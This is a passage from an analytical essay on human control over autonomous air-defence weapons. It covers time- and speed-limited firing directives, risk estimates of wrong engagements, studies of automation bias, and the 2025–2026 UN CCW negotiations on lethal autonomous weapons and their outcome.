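| Description of the weapon | Reach, reaction time, and errors found in tests |
| Conditions of use | The ship's position, the weather and the civil flight schedule |
| Permitted missions and limits | Only objects faster than 200 m/s, for six hours |
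| Legal and other rules | The law of war and the current rules of engagement |
| The commander's goals and attitude to risk | Accept more danger to the ship to avoid firing at airliners |
| Responsibilities | The maker answers for the software, the captain for the settings, and the operator for using "hold fire" |
| Safety procedures | Steps to take if the IFF equipment fails |
| Handling of damage | How to make a damaged gun safe |
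| Records | Every track, classification and order |

Setting the speed limit is a good use of the time before the attack. The limit protects airliners and helicopters without requiring anyone to react, and it depends on a measured speed instead of the computer's classification of the object. It would not protect a fast fighter returning to its carrier.

Devitt says that a directive covers a specified period but gives no rule for when it lapses early. The medical evidence in the chapter suggests that one is needed. Advance care directives have often failed to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes in ways nobody foresaw. A ship's situation can also change a lot in six hours. A good directive would therefore end early if the IFF equipment fails, the ship moves closer to the air route, or a new watch takes over. The captain could then renew it after a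 short check of the kind the Gettysburg's new watch lacked.

Early expiry is also risky, because a gun that switches to "hold fire" without warning leaves the ship exposed. An alarm a few minutes beforehand would give the captain time to decide whether to extend the authorisation.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the Dutch government's view that control at the planning stage can be enough, because civilians may arrive after the launch. Their objection is strongest for drones that search an area for hours, and weaker for a gun on a crewed ship, where the captain can amend the directive at any time before an attack. Devitt argues that anyone who thinks a particular autonomous weapon is justified should set out the reasons and limits in a document that others can examine, but does not argue that any such weapon is justified. In Devitt's view, a commander who signs without having received all the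 relevant facts is not fully responsible, so anyone who withholds bad test results from a captain also weakens the captain's accountability.

### Intervention in proportion to risk

In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022), the legal scholar Tim McFarland finds that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, does not prescribe any particular type or degree of human intervention. But it gives people duties, such as taking precautions to spare civilians when they plan or carry out an attack. They must therefore know enough about the weapon and its surroundings, and have enough influence over it, to fulfil those duties.

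McFarland treats this as a matter of managing risk. Armed forces already use many weapons that nobody can recall, including some missiles in flight, so the lack of a veto does not by itself make an attack unlawful. The need for intervention grows with the risk that the weapon will do something the law forbids. McFarland gives no formula, but the earlier calculation of expected wrong engagements expresses part of the idea once it includes the operator:

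R = n × e × (1 − s)

R is the expected number of wrong engagements, n is the number of civil aircraft that come within range, e is the chance that the gun misclassifies one as a missile, and s is the share of those mistakes that the operator stops in time.

If 60 aircraft pass in six hours and the gun misidentifies one in 1,000, the expected number of wrong engagements without an operator's veto is 0.06, or about one in every 17 six-hour periods. An operator who stops half the mistakes reduces this to 0.03. Leaving the gun on automatic for only 36 minutes reduces it to 0.006 without a veto, the same as having an operator who stops nine in ten mistakes over the full six hours. A captain who can shorten the period or divert the aircraft therefore needs to rely much less on the operator.

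The formula treats each mistake as separate, but McFarland also warns of "runaway failure", in which a system keeps doing the wrong thing and nobody can intervene. If a software fault makes the gun classify every climbing aircraft as a missile, the operator may be too late to save the first airliner. The next is on average six minutes away, however, so a "hold fire" button is still worth having.

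McFarland's approach suits the gun better than a fixed level of control does, because it accounts for the target's speed, the air traffic and the condition of the equipment. But it does not set a limit on acceptable risk, so two conscientious captains could accept very different values of R. Both would also have to guess e, because few weapons have been tested enough to measure it. Sharkey's levels are too rigid for missile defence, but an inspector can check whether a crew has followed them.

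### How well people check a machine in a hurry

Much depends on s, the share of errors that a person can catch. Laboratory simulations of drone control that compared approval with veto control have produced conflicting results. In one target-finding task, operators performed better under approval control than under veto or manual control. In another simulation, each operator managed four highly automated drones and had a limited time to destroy a list of targets. Veto control gave the best results on several measures, although operators under veto control have also shown automation bias. Veto control can evidently improve average performance without making people good at catching the machine's mistakes.

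*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2023), is the largest study of advice in a military setting. Horowitz also worked on the Pentagon's directive. The study tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then made a recommendation, and the person could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

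People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it and that more knowledge makes them careful.

However, a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The task was also very hard. In practice rounds without time pressure, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser, especially one that has supposedly been tested extensively. The study is therefore better evidence of who follows AI advice than of who trusts it too much.

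*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a follow-up in which 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers, did the same task in May 2025. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were at most 25 years old and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice (summary statistics) | 14% | 23% |
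| Changed answer (comparison of treatments) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| With a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| With an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| With an AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| With a human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The paper gives two different sets of overall rates, but in both the cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public. They also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public hardly did. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest military education may be the reason.

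The practice scores suggest another explanation. Cadets who could recognise the aircraft needed less advice than the public, who were close to guessing. The surveys were also three years apart, during which familiarity with AI grew, and only 45 per cent of the invited cadets completed theirs. The cadets' response to the information about testing is more persuasive because the advisers' descriptions were assigned at random. It suggests that crews can make good use of test results if they receive them.

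In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9 per cent of 1,592 trials. Wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. If half the advice was wrong and about half the first answers were right, people with a correct answer received wrong advice in roughly a quarter of the trials, and gave up their answer in about a third of those. If a gun's operator did the same, s could be no higher than about two-thirds, even when the operator had already recognised the aircraft.

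A real operator's task is probably harder than the participants' task. Participants answered before they saw the advice, whereas the gun's operator sees the computer's label first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier findings that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies, so the operator of a very reliable gun may be less watchful. They also cite the Vincennes as a case of harmful distrust, saying that its crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis, but Aegis had only recorded correct data and an operator had chosen the label.

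*Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment closer to supervision. Participants watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. When a critical situation arose, a sound signalled that they had to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and they had up to seven seconds to choose one of as many as six actions or reject them all. In the last trial every action led to a crash, though some looked plausible, and participants then answered questions about moral responsibility. Similarly, a gun's operator can have a working button but no way to know whether pressing it will save an airliner or lose the ship.

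None of these experiments tested the situation the gun's operator would face, a single error after hours of correct operation. Until an experiment does, a captain would be wise to assume that s is close to zero for anything the gun labels as a missile. Safety then has to come from the speed limit, a shorter period on automatic and fewer aircraft nearby.

### Whether air defence has made control meaningless

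Bode and Watts think missile defence has set a bad precedent, whereas proposals that exempt it treat it as the safe case. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems, studied four systems involved in shootdowns, and concluded that human control had become "meaningless" in two ways. Operators cannot deliberate, because the systems are too fast and the operators' tasks are too complex. Human control has also come to mean less over the decades, as armed forces have automated one function after another.

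Bode and Watts argue that armed forces have come to regard this reduced role as normal without openly deciding that it should be. Governments may then accept equally weak control over other weapons, even while their diplomats negotiate a stricter standard. Bode and Watts propose writing three conditions into international law. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decisions instead of trusting it too readily. The gun's operator could meet the first two conditions through training and a good briefing at the start of the watch, but six seconds is too short to scrutinise the machine's decisions.

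The usual reply is that these weapons protect people who would otherwise die, and that armed forces use them only for a narrow task. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that nobody in international forums has objected to Iron Dome or MANTIS identifying and engaging targets autonomously. The reply is convincing for a ship's gun in mid-ocean, because insisting on the third condition when a missile is seconds away would leave the crew undefended and protect hardly anyone.

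This argument is less convincing near an air route, where the gun protects the crew but passengers overhead bear much of the risk and gain nothing. The task also stays narrow only to the extent that the machine identifies targets correctly, and Patriot misclassified tracks in 2003. Limits on measured speed, place and time are more reliable because they still apply when the computer misclassifies a target.

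Human control has not declined everywhere. American forces, for example, tightened the rules on human consent to Patriot launches after the accidents of 2003. Bode and Watts acknowledge that armed forces have made some tactical changes, but say that these have not led them to fundamentally rethink whether further automation is desirable. People aboard the Vincennes also made the decision to fire, as did people near Tehran in 2020, by Iran's account. Those two cases give more support to the demand that operators understand the situation than to the claim that automation has taken the decision away from them.

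Bode and Watts want governments to disclose how they operate such weapons in practice. Without revealing how to defeat their guns, navies could publish how many hours a year the guns are in automatic mode with civil aircraft in range, and how often an operator stops an engagement. If those hours were few and mostly far from air routes, the claim that these weapons have a narrow task would be much easier to believe.

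## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons: chain of command and limits on use

Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow automatic missile defence only under an exception that governments had agreed on. Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols each cover one kind of weapon, and the latest dates from 2003. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

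In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of governmental experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The elements are building blocks for an agreement that might or might not be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft and revised it as the talks went on.

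### The draft of December 2025

The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibits using an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. For other autonomous weapons it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures such as these:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations.
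- Commanders limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon may carry out by itself.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a person, for instance by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

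Before deployment, states should also review the weapon's legality, test it with realistic simulations, train its commanders and operators, and reduce automation bias as far as possible.

The draft does not specify which level of command may switch on an automatic mode. Either a lieutenant in a control station or a general could do so, provided that the officer belongs to a responsible chain of command. Armed forces are organised too differently for one rule about ranks, but a state could comply with the draft without deciding who holds the authority at any given time.

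The draft does not require approval control or veto control either. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 Robert in den Bosch asked delegations whether people could exercise control indirectly, "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". The draft's measures imply that they can, since limits on area, time and targets all take effect before the weapon fires. Pre-authorisation is therefore enough if its limits are tight enough, and the draft leaves each state to judge how tight they must be.

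### What changed by September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed stopping the clock that evening, and the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Functionally integrated" weapons and components | Weapons and components "operating together" |
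| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Knowledge of the weapon | States ensure that people understand its capabilities and limitations | People can understand its use and expected effects |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must", though Turkey reads this as covering only existing duties |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States refrain, with narrow exceptions | Deleted |

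In den Bosch explained most of the changes when he presented a revised draft on 3 September. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he deleted the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia would have liked the draft to mention transfers and the risk of diversion.

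The wording on knowledge changed because the chair believed nobody can guarantee that people understand a weapon. This small change could matter. Before 2003, the Army could have understood from its own tests that Patriot misclassified tracks, yet it did not train its crews accordingly. That situation would satisfy the September wording more easily than the December wording.

Delegations were still debating the wording on control in the final week. In March they had stressed the need for strong international rules to uphold human control, according to Varella (2026, *CCW Report*, Vol. 14, No. 2). The chair, Robert in den Bosch, set aside the evening of 3 September for informal talks on the paragraphs about the human role. The choice between "judgement" and "control" matters most for fast weapons, because a commander can exercise judgement hours in advance but can hardly control a six-second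 engagement.

Judgement is a weaker requirement than control because it depends on what a person believes, whereas control depends on what the person can affect. The Patriot director near Karbala seems to have judged that the order would only ready the launchers, but it allowed the system to fire. In the United Nations debate in September, one delegation gave another reason for keeping the word "control", which was that it helps establish who is legally responsible if the weapon's use violates the law. The compromise kept both "judgement" and "control", but the chair and Turkey left out "context-appropriate" when they described the requirement.

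The limits on use are harder to trace through the last two days. On 3 September, in den Bosch split one of the control measures in two but kept all its content, because many delegations thought it essential. Turkey's statement the next day shows that the text still included a measure on mission parameters. These public accounts do not show whether the limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements kept their December wording through the final night. Austria later complained of deleted paragraphs and of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down", although the report still left open the possibility of further action.

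### A missile battery left on automatic

Suppose a commander leaves a missile defence battery on automatic overnight to protect a city from ballistic missiles, with an operator on watch who can stop an engagement. The characterisation in the final report covers any system that can find, choose and attack a target without action by its operator, "in a way that results in loss of life". The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The battery can act without its operator, because it can complete an engagement while the operator only watches. It is less clear whether an engagement would result in loss of life, since a ballistic missile carries no one.

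Shortly before the report's adoption, in den Bosch stated his understanding that the passage applies to a system based on what it can do, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered wording based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. A battery that can hit an aircraft can kill people, as Patriot did in 2003, so on this reading the text covers it even if its owners intend to use it only against missiles. The Pentagon's directive instead exempts such a battery from senior review because of its intended use.

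In den Bosch also distinguished a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as one formation, from a class of targets from which the machine selects. "Ballistic missiles heading for the city" is a class, so restricting the battery to them is a useful limit, but the text still covers the battery.

A government could still contest this, because the chair's explanation was spoken and the report leaves room for later changes to the characterisation. The December draft expressly mentioned that certain types of system might be excluded, and states that depend on missile defence have an obvious reason to seek an exclusion. Read literally, the capability test also includes a battery under approval control, since its crew could switch it to automatic. That would place little extra burden on the owners, because a crew that approves every shot already provides much of the control the text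 requires.

Sari raises a different problem with the words "operating together". The older phrase, "functionally integrated", excluded equipment that a weapon could do without, such as a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. In den Bosch thought the new phrase meant the same thing. Sari doubts it, and warns that non-weapon assets might need legal review because they could feed data to a weapon. The broader reading has an advantage for air defence. Reviewers who examined each battery alone could easily miss interference between neighbouring radars, which may have caused the false track near Karbala.

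The December measures give the battery's commander fairly concrete tasks. The order to switch to automatic would name the officer responsible and expire when the warning of an attack ended. It would permit fire only at tracks whose predicted path ended in the defended area. The commander would also ask for the airspace above the city to be closed.

A cap on the number of engagements is less familiar, but it can take less time than approving each shot. In the earlier Patriot example, with ten incoming missiles, one minute for decisions and 15 seconds for each, an officer who approves every shot can engage only four. If the battery may fire at four targets automatically before an officer has to renew the permission, it engages four at once, four more after 15 seconds and the last two after 30. If the tracks are false, the battery stops after four shots unless the officer renews the permission.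 However, a cap does not protect the first aircraft fired on by mistake, so it would not have saved the American pilot in 2003.

Deactivation offers less protection than it seems to, because a "hold fire" order only prevents further launches. An interceptor already homing by itself will continue unless it has a self-destruct mechanism. The draft accepts either a "hold fire" order or self-destruction, and it does not define "timely".

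The rule against changing mission parameters would not have helped in 2003 either, because Patriot applied fixed instructions to objects it had misclassified. The rule is more useful for a future battery whose software keeps learning in service, since an update might lead it to classify more kinds of object as missiles.

The commander depends on others to test the weapon. The draft calls for realistic simulations, but sets no number of trials and does not require anyone to check the simulations against live firings. It also requires states to have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may violate humanitarian law. Shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake is generally not such a violation, so the deaths of the three airmen in 2003 might not have triggered this duty, and near misses would not.

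### The dispute over new law

Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies in full to these weapons and sees no convincing case for further restrictions. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told a preparatory meeting that human control was important but that each state should decide its form. Russia added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, which they might if better sensors prevented mistaken attacks. But in July 2026 a Russian drone that probably chose its own target killed three people at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, which weakens the case for letting each state decide the form of control.

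Russia has a point about the prohibitions, many of which restate existing law. An indiscriminate weapon is illegal whether or not a computer aims it. The control measures add more, because the general duty to take precautions does not specifically require a battery commander to set an expiry time or a cap on engagements. Russia would leave those details to national discretion.

Turkey joined the consensus but opposes using the elements as a step towards a binding treaty. It stated that references to control and human judgement "should not be read as requiring constant direct human control" over every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey reads the text as allowing a weapon to act by itself within parameters that a person has already authorised, including for self-protection and navigation. This reading is fair because the text relies on limits set in advance, and missile defence could not function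 under a stricter reading. But it applies equally to a battery authorised for ten minutes and a drone authorised to hunt for a day. They differ only in their limits, so a government that adopts Turkey's reading but sets loose limits gives up most of the control.

Turkey also has a legal objection to the word "must". It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that requires members to review new weapons, and it did not want the word to impose that duty indirectly.

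Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law was not written for machines that select targets. Austria wants one set of rules because differing national interpretations could undermine the law. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The second prohibition could cover a missile battery whose owners had never tested how it classifies airliners.

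The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the draft's statement that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but argued that accountability means little unless people have meaningful control over the weapon. The Vincennes and Gettysburg cases complicate this argument, since both captains decided to fire. But with an automatic battery, the officer who allowed the mode, the engineers who set the classification rules and the operator who had a few seconds to object could each blame the others. The draft's chain of command would be most useful in such a case, if the order named one of them as responsible.

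Support for a treaty looks overwhelming or merely substantial, depending on the question:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, August 2026 | Over 70, of which 66 were CCW members |
| Voted in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiations on "an instrument", October 2026 | 163, with 5 against and 9 abstaining |
| Supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, middle of the Review Conference | 98 |

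The first count, from a Stop Killer Robots briefing (2026), includes 66 CCW members, just over half of the 128. The October resolution attracted more votes partly because "an instrument" need not be binding. Even so, the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

### The Review Conference of November 2026

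The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 to negotiate a protocol, with a draft by the end. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. The United States preferred voluntary norms.

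Most states that took a position initially supported a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened over the last two days. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts, and then simply an instrument. In the text on the screen at about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, states would still "negotiate" the instrument, and it would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

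The conference gave the expert group a two-year mandate to draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, states will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only when the drafting is finished. The mandate ends in 2028, but no rule is due to take effect by then, and a single state can still refuse a binding protocol.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Løvold concluded that governments serious about such rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. The result is a limited advance. The experts will now write the instrument itself rather than elements of one, but they do not know what legal force it will have or whether it will prohibit anything.

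### What the elements could change without legal force

A non-binding text can still influence national rules. A ministry drafting a manual or buying a battery could copy the text's limits on duration, area and number of engagements without anyone else's consent. Allies could use the same limits to compare their procedures before putting their batteries under one command. Opposition politicians and journalists could ask a government that joined the consensus how long its batteries run in automatic mode and who authorised it.

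Governments that already take testing and command seriously will respond most readily to such pressure, while a government that hides the evidence after an accident has little reason to respond. In a war, a commander who expects a raid will also find it easier to lift a voluntary limit than a legal one, although military orders can bind the commander to a limit even when no treaty does.

A binding treaty would still be difficult to verify. Satellite images can show how many launchers there are, but not whether they fire automatically or only with an operator's approval, and crews can change that setting in a moment. Inspectors would need access to the software and the engagement records. Turkey has stated that nothing in the experts' report should require it to share source code, training data or proprietary technology, and the December draft provides only for a voluntary exchange of practices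 on legal reviews.

Evidence gathered after an incident is more promising. If each battery kept a protected record of its mode, its tracks and every order to change the mode, investigators could establish who had authorised automatic fire and whether the limits were in force. States could agree to share the relevant part with any country whose citizens died. Canada had no such record for Flight 752 and had to rely largely on Iran's account. Investigators would still learn nothing about a battery that never makes a visible mistake, but keeping records would give commanders a reason to respect the limits before any incident.

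Treaty supporters could also write binding rules outside the CCW, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Both would probably stay out, as would other states that make the most capable weapons. The treaty might still cover many users. Bode and Watts counted at least 89 armed forces with air defence systems, while Stop Killer Robots says only about a dozen governments oppose a binding instrument. Governments that do not oppose a treaty may still not join it, and a member under attack might ignore it. But members that buy air defence batteries abroad could require an expiry time, a cap on automatic engagements and a protected record as conditions of purchase. The manufacturer could then supply the same functions to its own country's armed forces.
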